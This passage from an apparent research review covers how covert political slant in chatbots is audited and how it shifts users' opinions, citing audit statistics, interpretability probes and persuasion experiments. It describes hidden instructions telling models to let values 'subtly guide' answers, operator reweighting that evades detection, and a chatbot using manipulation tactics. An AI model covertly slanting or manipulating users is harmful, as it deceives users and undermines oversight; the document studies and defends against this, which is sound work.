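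Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test to compare a chatbot's answers over time. An auditor writes some general questions on a sensitive topic, saves several answers to each, and later asks the same questions again. Software converts all the answers to embeddings, averages each batch and calculates how similar the two averages are.

The auditor then has to find out how similar the old and new answers would be if nothing had changed. For each question, a program repeatedly mixes them, splits them at random into two new batches and recalculates the similarity. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits produce batches as dissimilar as the real ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Kröger and Barkett count a difference as a change if fewer than 5% of splits do this.

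The researchers tried the method on models after giving them hidden instructions. Some instructions gave the model a religious outlook. Others gave it a belief in a conspiracy theory and told it to let its values "subtly guide" its answers without mentioning them. The questions were about politics in general and did not refer to the theory. The researchers also wrote a conservative Christian version of the long prompt that xAI publishes for Grok 4. To check for false alarms, some tests used the same instructions in both batches.

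| Hidden instruction | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious outlook | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
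| Altered Grok prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Overall, the test detected 444 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 tries. The Grok result is weaker than it looks because all 37 detections involve the same altered prompt.

The test detects change of any kind, and most changes have nothing to do with politics. The researchers who devised the original version found that even typing errors in a prompt can set it off. A new version of the model probably would too, as would a week of unusual news if the chatbot searches the web. After an alarm, the auditor has to compare the two batches by some other method, such as measuring argument salience, to see whether the change favoured a side. Regular monitoring also produces false alarms even when nothing has changed. With a 5% threshold, someone who checked 20 topics every week would expect about one false alarm a week.

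The main practical constraint is the need for a record of earlier answers, with several answers to each question from the same model, collected before the change. Outsiders can't create this record afterwards, because they can't run the old instruction once the company has replaced it. The test also can't detect a slant that was already there when the record began, including any latent slant the model had from its release, because both batches of answers would contain it. Velez and colleagues suggest that audits could catch covert persuasion, and these results support them for one case, a new instruction in a chatbot that someone was already monitoring. A monitor using a blank account could still miss an instruction that applied only to certain users.

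MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* reports that researchers put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 and collected over 16 million responses. For the 2026 midterms, MIT researchers asked a fixed set of questions every few days and varied details such as the user's location and party (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). The Princeton researchers cite this project, the LLM Election Observatory, as an audit that doesn't reflect how people use chatbots. It could still serve as a baseline, since comparing answers over time mainly requires the conditions to stay the same.

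The 2024 data also show how hard such changes are to interpret. Fortune (2025) reported that as the campaign went on, the models associated Donald Trump more with words such as "competent" and "trustworthy", and Kamala Harris more with words such as "charismatic". The researchers cautioned that factors other than campaign events might have caused these shifts. For instance, the companies could have updated their models in the same weeks.

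### Why answers alone can't show where a slant came from

Suppose an auditor has established that a chatbot's answers on rent caps favour landlords. The slant could have come from the model's training, or the operator could have added it later. Camargo proves that the auditor cannot tell which from the answers alone, however many they collect.

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. Whoever runs the model can change the probabilities before the pick. Say a model's training has left it equally likely to open with landlords or with tenants, and the operator wants landlords first 60% of the time. The operator's software only has to multiply:

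landlords: 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6
tenants: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Another model might learn during training to open with landlords 60% of the time, and its operator might change nothing. The two chatbots would open with landlords equally often, so their openings wouldn't show which operator interfered.

The same trick works for any word *w*. If P(w) is the probability from training and Q(w) is the one the operator wants, the software multiplies by Q(w) ÷ P(w), and

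P(w) × Q(w) ÷ P(w) = Q(w).

An operator can exactly reproduce the behaviour of a differently trained model by adjusting the chance of each word at every step, as long as the original model already gives some chance to every word the operator wants. The two chatbots' answers would then have the same statistics, so a larger sample would reduce random error but would not help tell them apart.

The proof shows that perfect imitation is possible, but operators may not achieve it. A hidden instruction written in English is much cruder and can leave traces. Grok, for example, told a user that its creators had instructed it to talk about South Africa. Changing the probabilities directly leaves no such text for a user to extract.

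Auditors can often learn more about the cause by changing one part of the system and keeping the rest the same. The Princeton researchers could attribute the shift they found to memory because ChatGPT lets users turn memory on or off. If a news app's answers favour landlords and the same model's answers through the programming interface do not, the cause is probably something the app adds, such as its instructions or its choice of sources. This assumes that the app uses the same model, which an outsider may be unable to check. Users also cannot turn off a hidden instruction or undo a model's training.

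Camargo proposes that operators run their models on secure hardware that issues signed records of the model version, the instructions and any changes to the probabilities. Independent reviewers could then see what was running on a particular day. They would still have to judge whether an instruction was fair, and the records would not reveal a slant from training.

### Inside one model before and after post-training

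Researchers can study the effect of training directly if a company releases a model's weights, the numbers it learned. Meta released versions of Llama 3.1 8B from before and after post-training. Tam compared the two to test whether post-training removes a model's partisan knowledge or only keeps it out of the text it writes.

Tam measured partisanship with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input instead of its words. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the finished model and trained probes to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. The best probe used the 18th of the model's 32 layers and scored a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time. In effect, this probe defines a direction in the model's internal activity that separates the parties. A text's partisan score is its position along that direction,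 with positive numbers on the Republican side.

Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak.

| Partisan score of the 84 prompts | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| SD | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The range shrank more than fourfold, and the generated text also changed. When given "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the earlier version continued in the voice of that conservative think tank, while the finished version described the organisation and listed its positions.

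After post-training, the average score was on the Republican side, although Tam judged the text to be neutral. To explain this, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to recognisable patterns. About 68% of the average score was a constant learned from the congressional tweets. Most of what the features added came from one that responds to formal, numbered writing, which was more common in Republican tweets and which the finished model uses for nearly every topic. Someone who looked only at the average would have mistaken these effects for a right-wing lean.

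Five other features responded to recognisable partisan content, such as progressive advocacy or attacks on Joe Biden. They were occasionally active before post-training, but afterwards none was active on any of the 84 prompts. Tam then strengthened two of them while the models were writing. With the anti-Biden feature strengthened, the model from before post-training called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the post-trained model still described them in an even tone. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but stopped it from affecting the text.

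The connection may partly remain. In earlier experiments that Tam describes, pushing the finished model along the whole partisan direction, instead of along single features, made it reverse its stance and invent political authorities. This is also better evidence that the structure survived than the result Tam points out, that both versions' partisan scores moved by the same amount when the features were strengthened. The scores moved equally because the same numbers were added to both versions.

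If partisan structure survives in this way, a user's apparent politics might activate it. Tam suggests, but did not test, that clues about the user could build up in the model's internal activity over a conversation and make its answers favour one side. This could explain the shift in the Princeton audit, but there are simpler explanations, such as ChatGPT stressing the issues a user had mentioned before.

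Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and Meta post-trained it without reinforcement learning, so larger and newer models may work differently. The probe was trained on politicians' tweets, which are short and often combative, so it might not detect partisanship in a long, polite answer that gives landlords four paragraphs and tenants two sentences. The five inactive features have the same weakness, because the autoencoder was trained on the same tweets and could have missed the features that the finished model uses for politics in conversation.

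The two versions' scores in the table are also less directly comparable than they appear, because Tam trained the probe on the finished model. Tam warns against reading the earlier version's scores as partisan, so part of the narrowing may reflect general changes in how the model represents text. Tam did not measure how much emphasis the answers gave to each side, so an answer that Tam counted as neutral could still have the kind of slant that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured.

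Outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because the developers don't release the weights. The developers could do it themselves with a probe trained on balanced answers that differ only in emphasis.

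## Experiments with chatbots not told to persuade

Researchers can test whether a chatbot's ordinary answers change opinions by showing some people output from a model that wasn't told to persuade, then comparing their opinions with those of people who read something else.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 participants, chosen to resemble the US population, read summaries of two events from American history. One was the Seattle general strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up departments of ethnic studies.

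Some participants read text from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to act as a "historian and teacher", with no political instruction. Two more groups read summaries that GPT-4o wrote after the researchers gave it liberal or conservative opinions from survey data. All the summaries were factually accurate. Everyone then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether a curriculum should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

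| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. The effect on any one person is tiny. If you picked one reader of each text at random, the GPT-4o reader would be the more liberal of the two about 54% of the time.

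The experiment uses Wikipedia as its reference point, so it can't show whether GPT-4o leans left or Wikipedia leans right. However, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to frame similar events, including anti-union protests, in liberal terms, even with a simpler instruction.

### An effect overall but not in any group

When Shu and colleagues divided the readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default summaries had no significant effect on any of the three groups. This is consistent with the overall effect, because "not significant" only means that the data can't distinguish an effect from zero, and each group contains far fewer people than the whole sample.

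Suppose that the four kinds of summary had equal numbers of readers, which makes 478 each. The standard error of the difference between two of them is then

√(2 ÷ 478) ≈ 0.065 SD,

so an effect of 0.14 SD is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. If the readers also split evenly by ideology, each comparison has about 159 people on each side. The standard error rises to 0.112 SD, and the same effect is only about 1.2 standard errors from zero. Even if the summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by exactly 0.14 SD each, any one group would have roughly a one-in-four chance of a significant result. All three would miss more than 40% of the time.

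The liberal framing had about twice as large an effect, and it was significant in all three groups (0.18 to 0.21 points), which supports this explanation. The groups were apparently big enough to detect an effect of 0.2 points but not one of 0.1.

Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which weighs "no effect" against a range of possible effects. It gave moderate support to "no effect" within each group. That result depends on the range, since a small real effect can look more like zero than like the large effects an analysis allows for. Still, it counts against the explanation above.

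The other reason is that random assignment may, by chance, have put more liberals in the group that read the default summaries. The overall result is a simple difference between averages, so this imbalance would make it too high. If liberals score 1.2 points above conservatives on these questions, replacing four in every hundred readers who were conservatives with liberals would raise the average by 0.04 × 1.2 ≈ 0.05 points, half the reported effect. The analysis by ideology largely avoids this problem. A small real effect still seems the most likely explanation, but the result only just passed the significance threshold and rests on two events, so the experiment needs repeating.

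### Changes without a control group

An earlier experiment, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), reported a more dramatic result on the US presidential race, when Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the expected candidates. The researchers had 695 registered voters exchange five messages with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. They told the models to discuss the two candidates' policies with the voter but did not tell them to change anyone's mind. Before and after the conversation, each voter divided 100 points between the candidates.

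Biden's average rose from 50.8 points to 52.4. The researchers also counted everyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points as a vote for that candidate, and by this count Biden's lead grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. The second result sounds much bigger because a voter who went from 50 points to 51 counts as a new vote. Among 695 voters, the lead grew by about 27 votes, with each move from Trump to undecided or from undecided to Biden adding one.

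Both results come from comparing people only with themselves a few minutes earlier, so anything else that happened in those minutes could be the cause. Thinking hard about policy can change someone's preference without a chatbot. One participant said that writing down their thoughts had made them more confident of their position. People may also guess what the researchers hope to find, or answer a little differently the second time.

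Random differences don't always average out. Trump supporters began by giving Biden 8.1 points, so a careless second answer could raise that number much more than it could lower it. Carelessness should also have lowered the number for Biden supporters, but it stayed at 93.1, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole shift.

To deal with these problems, Potter and colleagues collected answers from 240 more voters, who wrote down their thoughts on political topics instead of talking to a model. Compared with this control group, voters moved towards Biden by 1.5 points out of 100 after talking to Llama 3, 1.7 after Claude 3 and 2.3 after GPT-4. These differences are better evidence than the growth in Biden's lead. But the researchers describe the control group as an addition, so it's unclear whether voters were randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot. The two groups did have similar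 demographics and starting preferences.

The conversations were not very balanced. A model judge rated all three models as favouring Biden, whichever candidate the voter supported. In a separate test of 18 models, answers about the benefits of Biden's policies averaged 170 words, compared with 147 for Trump's. Answers about the drawbacks averaged 144 words for Biden's policies and 165 for Trump's.

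Some Trump supporters noticed that the models favoured Biden, and a few liked him even less afterwards. Llama 3, which favoured Biden most, raised his average score among undecided voters from 50 to 57 points, but among Trump supporters only from 6.8 to 7.6. GPT-4, which favoured him least, raised his score among Trump supporters from 8.2 to 11.5 and had no significant effect on undecided voters. This pattern is consistent with people resisting influence they notice. But the link between how strongly a model favoured Biden and how far Trump supporters moved was weak and could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

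### A chatbot told to give both sides

Only one of these experiments told a chatbot to give both sides. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps protect the environment. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5. The balanced version answered each of the user's points with one argument in support and one against. Another version always disagreed with the user, and a third always agreed.

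| Chatbot | People who changed their stance |
|---|---|
| Balanced | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Always disagreed | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Always agreed | 9 of 27 (33%) |

It would be a mistake to conclude that balanced answers changed the minds of 31% of users. Song and colleagues had no group that did without a chatbot, and going from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change. Suppose that nobody really changed their mind, but that one answer in six was careless and landed on the wrong one of two options. The share of people whose two answers differed would be

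2 × 1/6 × 5/6 ≈ 28%.

One in six is a high rate of careless answers for a conversation lasting minutes, but only a control group could rule it out. The chatbot that always agreed is a partial substitute for one, because it gave people little reason to abandon their view. A third of them still did. The share was no higher with the balanced chatbot (31%), so that chatbot may have had no effect of its own.

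With 29 people, the true rate for the balanced chatbot could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 49%. Better evidence is worth seeking because people in the study trusted the balanced chatbot more than the one that disagreed with them (5.5 versus 4.6 on a seven-point scale), so any slant in balanced answers would come from a source that people trust.

### Ten minutes of talk about feminism

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK to rate whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views, so the study could separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of putting an opinion into words.

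The researchers told all three versions of the chatbot that the person wanted to discuss whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. They instructed each version to keep its replies short and the conversation going. They also gave two versions a position to maintain "if tenable", but did not tell any version to persuade.

| Position given to GPT-4o | Shift compared with the control group | Shift in SDs of starting opinion |
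|---|---|---|
| None | −0.37 | −0.14 |
| Feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 | −0.36 |
| Feminism has gone too far | +0.38 | +0.14 |

People's opinions shifted in line with the chatbot's position, and all three shifts were significant. GPT-4o with no position moved people in the same direction as the version whose position was that feminism had not gone far enough, and about 40% as far. People who started out closer to "too far" moved more. The control group hardly changed (their two answers correlated at 0.94), so careless second answers can't explain these shifts.

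Either a latent slant in GPT-4o or better arguments on one side would explain the result. Frantzi and colleagues point out that there may be fewer coherent, widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far than there are for the other side. They also can't rule out that some people gave the answer they thought was more respectable. The conversations with no assigned position are the closest to everyday use, but the researchers didn't measure how evenly GPT-4o presented the two sides in them.

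The study's measurements suggest that GPT-4o argued one position better than the other. According to a model judge, it brought in new evidence in 98% of conversations when it held that feminism had not gone far enough, 88% when it held the opposite and 73% when it had no position. When arguing that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with the reasons of 92% of the users who agreed with it but only 25% of those who disagreed, often changing the subject instead. Users rated the three versions as about equally persuasive, even though one had shifted users' opinions more than twice as far as the others. Users' ratings of persuasiveness are therefore a poor substitute for measuring their opinions before and after the conversation.

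Frantzi and colleagues also report no connection between sycophancy and opinion change. This is limited evidence, because the judge found sycophancy in all but about 40 of the 452 conversations, leaving very few for comparison. The estimated effect was −0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.25, so the true effect could be as large as the whole shift produced by the chatbot with no position.

About 29% of the participants who passed the first attention check are missing from the final sample, mostly because of technical problems. Such losses can bias an experiment if they differ between conditions. The difference here was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064), which leaves some concern about bias.

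### When opposite shifts cancel

Average opinion can stay the same even when individual opinions change. Suppose 1,000 opponents of rent caps rate them at 30 out of 100 and 1,000 supporters rate them at 70. A chatbot that reinforces what each user already thinks moves the first group to 25 and the second to 75. The average is 50 before and after, so a study that reported only the average would show no effect, although the two sides are now 50 points apart instead of 40. The nine people who changed their stance after talking to Song and colleagues' balanced chatbot may also have moved in opposite directions, since the study doesn't report which way they went.

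The usual remedy is to look at each side separately, but each group is then smaller, so modest effects are harder to detect, as Shu and colleagues' study illustrates. Another remedy is to ignore direction and measure only how far each person's opinion moved. Jiang, Guo and colleagues did this in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a study for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. They found that people's opinions barely changed and that the chatbot's position changed more, which is the opposite of what the voice study concluded.

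*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports an experiment with 266 Americans, each given one of 50 topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Two groups debated their topics with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. The paper includes GPT-4o's instructions, which told it to start by strongly agreeing or strongly disagreeing, whichever was the opposite of the participant's view, but allowed it to "evolve" its stance if the user raised compelling points. For one of the two groups, GPT-4o also had a profile of the participant. The control group read a fixed statement against their view and could search the web.

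On a five-point scale, people's answers changed by an average of 0.87 points with the ordinary chatbot, 0.93 with the personalised one and 0.75 in the control group. Neither chatbot's result differed significantly from the control group's. GPT-4o's own position changed by 1.19 points in the ordinary version and 1.48 in the personalised one. Some of that change came from the experiment's design, which started GPT-4o at the end of the scale and allowed it to give way.

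Measuring distance without direction prevents opposite shifts from cancelling, but it also counts every random change as movement. Take two pairs of people, each of whom has just talked to a chatbot that argued against them:

| Answers before and after | Average change | Average distance moved | Average move towards the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supporter goes from 5 to 4 and an opponent from 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
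| One supporter goes from 4 to 5 and another from 4 to 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two pairs differ only in the last column. The chatbot persuaded both people in the first pair, while those in the second could be answering at random.

Jiang and colleagues did not report that column, but it is possible to work out a minimum from their other averages. The gap between the participant's position and the ordinary chatbot's narrowed from 3.46 points to 1.71. The chatbot's own movement accounts for 1.19 points of this, and the people must have covered the rest:

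(3.46 − 1.71) − 1.19 = 0.56 points towards the chatbot.

The true figure is slightly higher if any pair swapped sides, as two of the 84 did. In the control group the statement couldn't change, and the regression tables in *Beyond One-Way Influence* show a change in the gap of +0.02, so on average those people's positions barely moved. They changed their answers almost as much as the people who talked to the chatbot, but about as often away from the opposing view as towards it.

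So the participants were less stubborn than the main result suggests. A shift of 0.56 points is more than twice the largest effect in Shu and colleagues' experiment, which also used a five-point scale but with different questions. The same calculation gives at least 0.42 points for the personalised chatbot, so there is no sign here that knowing about the participants made it more persuasive. The study still provides little evidence about balanced answers, because GPT-4o openly argued for the other side.

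### Missing comparisons, old models and short sessions

None of these experiments compared a slanted chatbot with an unslanted one. The control groups wrote, read or spoke instead, so the results show the effect of the whole conversation, not just its slant. People also change their minds in deliberative polls, where organisers try hard to supply balanced material. Shu and colleagues came closest to isolating slant, because all their participants read about the same events, but Wikipedia and GPT-4o may have differed in style as well as emphasis. Researchers can make a cleaner comparison by deliberately giving a chatbot a hidden slant.

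The models are also old. The newest is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since retired. Later models may favour different sides, present both sides more evenly or argue better, any of which could change the size of the effect. Potter and colleagues tried only one version of their prompt and warn that another might have weakened or even reversed the effect.

All the experiments measured opinions within minutes of the conversation or the reading. Potter and colleagues note that the effects of political campaigning usually fade, and that the same message tends to work less well close to an election. A shift of 0.14 SD that disappeared overnight would hardly matter. If the effects of repeated conversations added up, the total could become large, but a study with a single session can't show whether the effects fade or accumulate.

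## Experiments with a hidden slant, and whether people notice

Researchers can isolate the effect of slant by giving some people a deliberately slanted tool and others a neutral one or none. Because they chose the slant, they know in advance which way opinions should move. Afterwards, they can ask people whether they noticed anything and compare the answers with what the tool did.

### Autocomplete that argues for one side

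An early experiment of this kind used a writing assistant instead of a chatbot. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without it. They were also more likely to express the assistant's opinion in a survey afterwards.

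Several of the same researchers then ran two more experiments, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) had 2,582 people write short essays. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

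In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, each about 24 words long, and could accept them by pressing tab. A control group wrote without help. A third group read the model's arguments as a list before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones, to make the study's purpose harder to guess.

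People who had the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than the control group did. The list had a smaller effect, so the shift doesn't come only from learning new arguments. However, the list appeared once, while the assistant's suggestions kept appearing and fitted whatever the person was writing. Either difference could explain the larger effect.

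About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. Comparing them with the control group isn't a randomised comparison, because they chose to reject the suggestions. But the most obvious bias would work against the finding. Opponents of testing had the most reason to reject suggestions that praised it, so this group should have been less favourable to testing than the control group, but it was more favourable.

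In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing essays about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. When one person typed "In my view", the assistant continued with an argument that the death penalty violates the US Constitution, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not.

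Few people seemed to realise what had happened. Science News reports that roughly three quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most people denied that it had influenced their thinking. The suggestions argued for only one side, a much cruder slant than a balanced answer would have. But fewer than three quarters may have missed the slant, because someone who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided might still have agreed with that description.

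Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. The researchers had expected the early warning to help, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. They might have missed a modest benefit, since the experiment divided 1,097 people among several groups.

Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations for the shift. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, work out what they think from reading their own words, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall. The first two are harder to apply to people who accepted no suggestions, unless they put the same ideas in their own words. Those two would also matter less when someone only reads a chatbot's answer, but they could apply when someone asks the chatbot to help write a letter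 to a councillor about rent caps.

### Chatbots with hidden partisan instructions

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without mentioning that it might be biased. According to the technology news site GeekWire, hidden instructions told the partisan versions to answer as a "radical left U.S. Democrat" or a "radical right U.S. Republican".

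Participants first gave their opinions on two obscure policies, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end) or the Lacey Act of 1900 (a law on trade in wildlife and plants). They then asked the chatbot about the policies and gave their opinions again. About 81% of first questions asked what the policy was, and only about 6% of participants asked for the model's opinion. Someone might use a chatbot in a similar way to read up on rent caps.

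The researchers compared the shifts using a regression whose coefficients convert to odds ratios:

odds ratio = e^coefficient, so a coefficient of 1.44 gives e^1.44 ≈ 4.2.

Here, a ratio of 4.2 means the odds of a more conservative shift were 4.2 times as high as with the neutral chatbot. A ratio below 1 means people shifted in a more liberal direction.

| Usual supporters of the policy | Participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
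|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| Conservatives | Republicans | 0.45 | 1.2 (not significant) |
| Liberals | Democrats | 1.0 (not significant) | 4.2 |
| Liberals | Republicans | 1.2 (not significant) | 4.1 |

On policies that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot seems to have had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral chatbot itself moved both parties in a liberal direction on those policies, which left less room for the liberal one to move them further. GPT-3.5 may have had a latent slant, or people may have learned what the Lacey Act does and liked it. Either way, anyone who assumed that the neutral chatbot had no effect would have underestimated how far the liberal one moved people.

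In a second task, participants acted as a mayor and divided a budget among four services, then discussed their choices with the chatbot. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats took 5.7 percentage points of the budget from education and 2.7 from welfare, and gave 5.5 more to veterans and 3.0 more to public safety. In this task, 48% of participants asked for the model's opinion, so some of the influence was open advice.

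Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the rhetoric in these budget conversations. The three versions of the chatbot used similar persuasion techniques, though the difference was close to significant (p = 0.07). They clearly differed in framing; for instance, the conservative version emphasized security more than the neutral one did. The researchers measured only how often the chatbots used each technique and framing, not which changed people's minds, so the analysis doesn't support GeekWire's report that framing was more effective than persuasion techniques.

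Afterwards, 54% of the people who had a partisan chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. They shifted about as much as those who didn't notice, which suggests that recognising a slant may not protect people from it. The evidence for this is weak, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge, because the sample was small and the experiment didn't control who noticed. Some people may have noticed because their chatbot pushed harder, which could also have moved them further and hidden any protection that noticing gave them.

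The researchers are more hopeful about teaching people how AI works, but their evidence for this is also thin. People who said they knew more about AI than the general public were significantly less affected in only one comparison (p = 0.01), among Democrats discussing conservative policies. There were about 12 comparisons in all, four for opinions and eight for budgets. If they were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong

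1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11% of the time.

### Value framing and slanted sources

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether framing alone can change opinions. In the study, 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. They rated their spending preference from 1 (a substantial decrease) to 8 (a substantial increase) before and after the conversation.

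| Chatbot | Average change | Difference from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| For lower spending | −0.44 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Neutral | −0.25 | – |
| For higher spending | +0.18 | +0.43 |

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of framing, because both slanted chatbots had hidden instructions to "persuasively convince" the user. Both were also instructed to appeal to the same value, fiscal conservatism, so they differed mainly in which side they argued for. A cleaner test would use chatbots instructed not to persuade anyone, and would vary only the values they stressed.

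Wise and colleagues also report that a chatbot can backfire if it clashes with a user's values, but their results give little reason to expect a slanted chatbot to push people's views the opposite way. After talking to the chatbot that argued for lower spending, 12 of 35 conservatives wanted higher spending than before. So did 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot, and a difference of three people could easily be chance. Among liberals, 11% wanted lower spending after hearing the case for higher spending, compared with 13% after talking to the neutral chatbot.

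An operator could also slant a chatbot's answers by choosing its sources. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. The researchers randomly varied whether the search results favoured or opposed this system, and whether the AI flattered the user. Slanted information strongly affected opinions, and flattery affected them less. Both effects were weaker among people who had already come across ranked-choice voting, which is consistent with framing working best on people who know little about a subject.

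People who trusted AI more beforehand were less affected by the slanted information, while those who tended to assume that machines are objective or accurate (the "machine heuristic") were more affected. The experiment compared favourable information with unfavourable information, so either slant would probably have had a smaller effect when compared with a fair answer.

### Warnings before a conversation

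Warnings did not help users of autocomplete, but they have worked better with chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning, a few sentences long, that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The researchers then had 3,208 Americans talk to a model that was trying to change their minds. GPT-4.1 discussed housing and zoning in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions in the second.

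On average, people who saw a warning changed their opinions 48% less than people who didn't (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some also learned which side the model would argue for, but this made no significant difference. The warnings had no significant effect on trust in generative AI in general.

The figure of 48% depends on how the researchers combined their results. They worked out the percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument and then averaged the percentages. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, the warnings made a difference of 2.06 points on a 100-point scale. People without a warning moved by an average of 8.42 points, so dividing one average by the other gives

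2.06 ÷ 8.42 ≈ 24%.

The two methods weight the topics differently, and the average of 8.42 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. The evidence that the warnings helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that they halved the effect.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic misconceptions shows that the content of a warning matters. In the journal version, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), talking to ChatGPT without any warning lowered agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A warning that its training data favoured the other party reduced that effect to 0.93 points. Adding details of the political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reduced it to 0.86 points, 28% less than with no warning.

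The third message told people that AI systems can still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. It didn't say which direction the bias might go, and it reduced the effect on opinions by almost nothing. The estimated reduction was 0.026 points, with a standard error of 0.089, so the largest plausible reduction is about 0.20 points, or 17% of the effect. Many chatbots show a milder notice, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes".

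Telling people that a text comes from an AI doesn't seem to help either. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy. Some saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, others saw one naming a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, the AI label did not significantly change this effect. Users of a chatbot already know that they are reading an AI's answer, so they would learn even less from such a label.

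### Disclosures during a conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface called DISARM, which points out manipulation as it happens. They had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. The chatbot could use 17 tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

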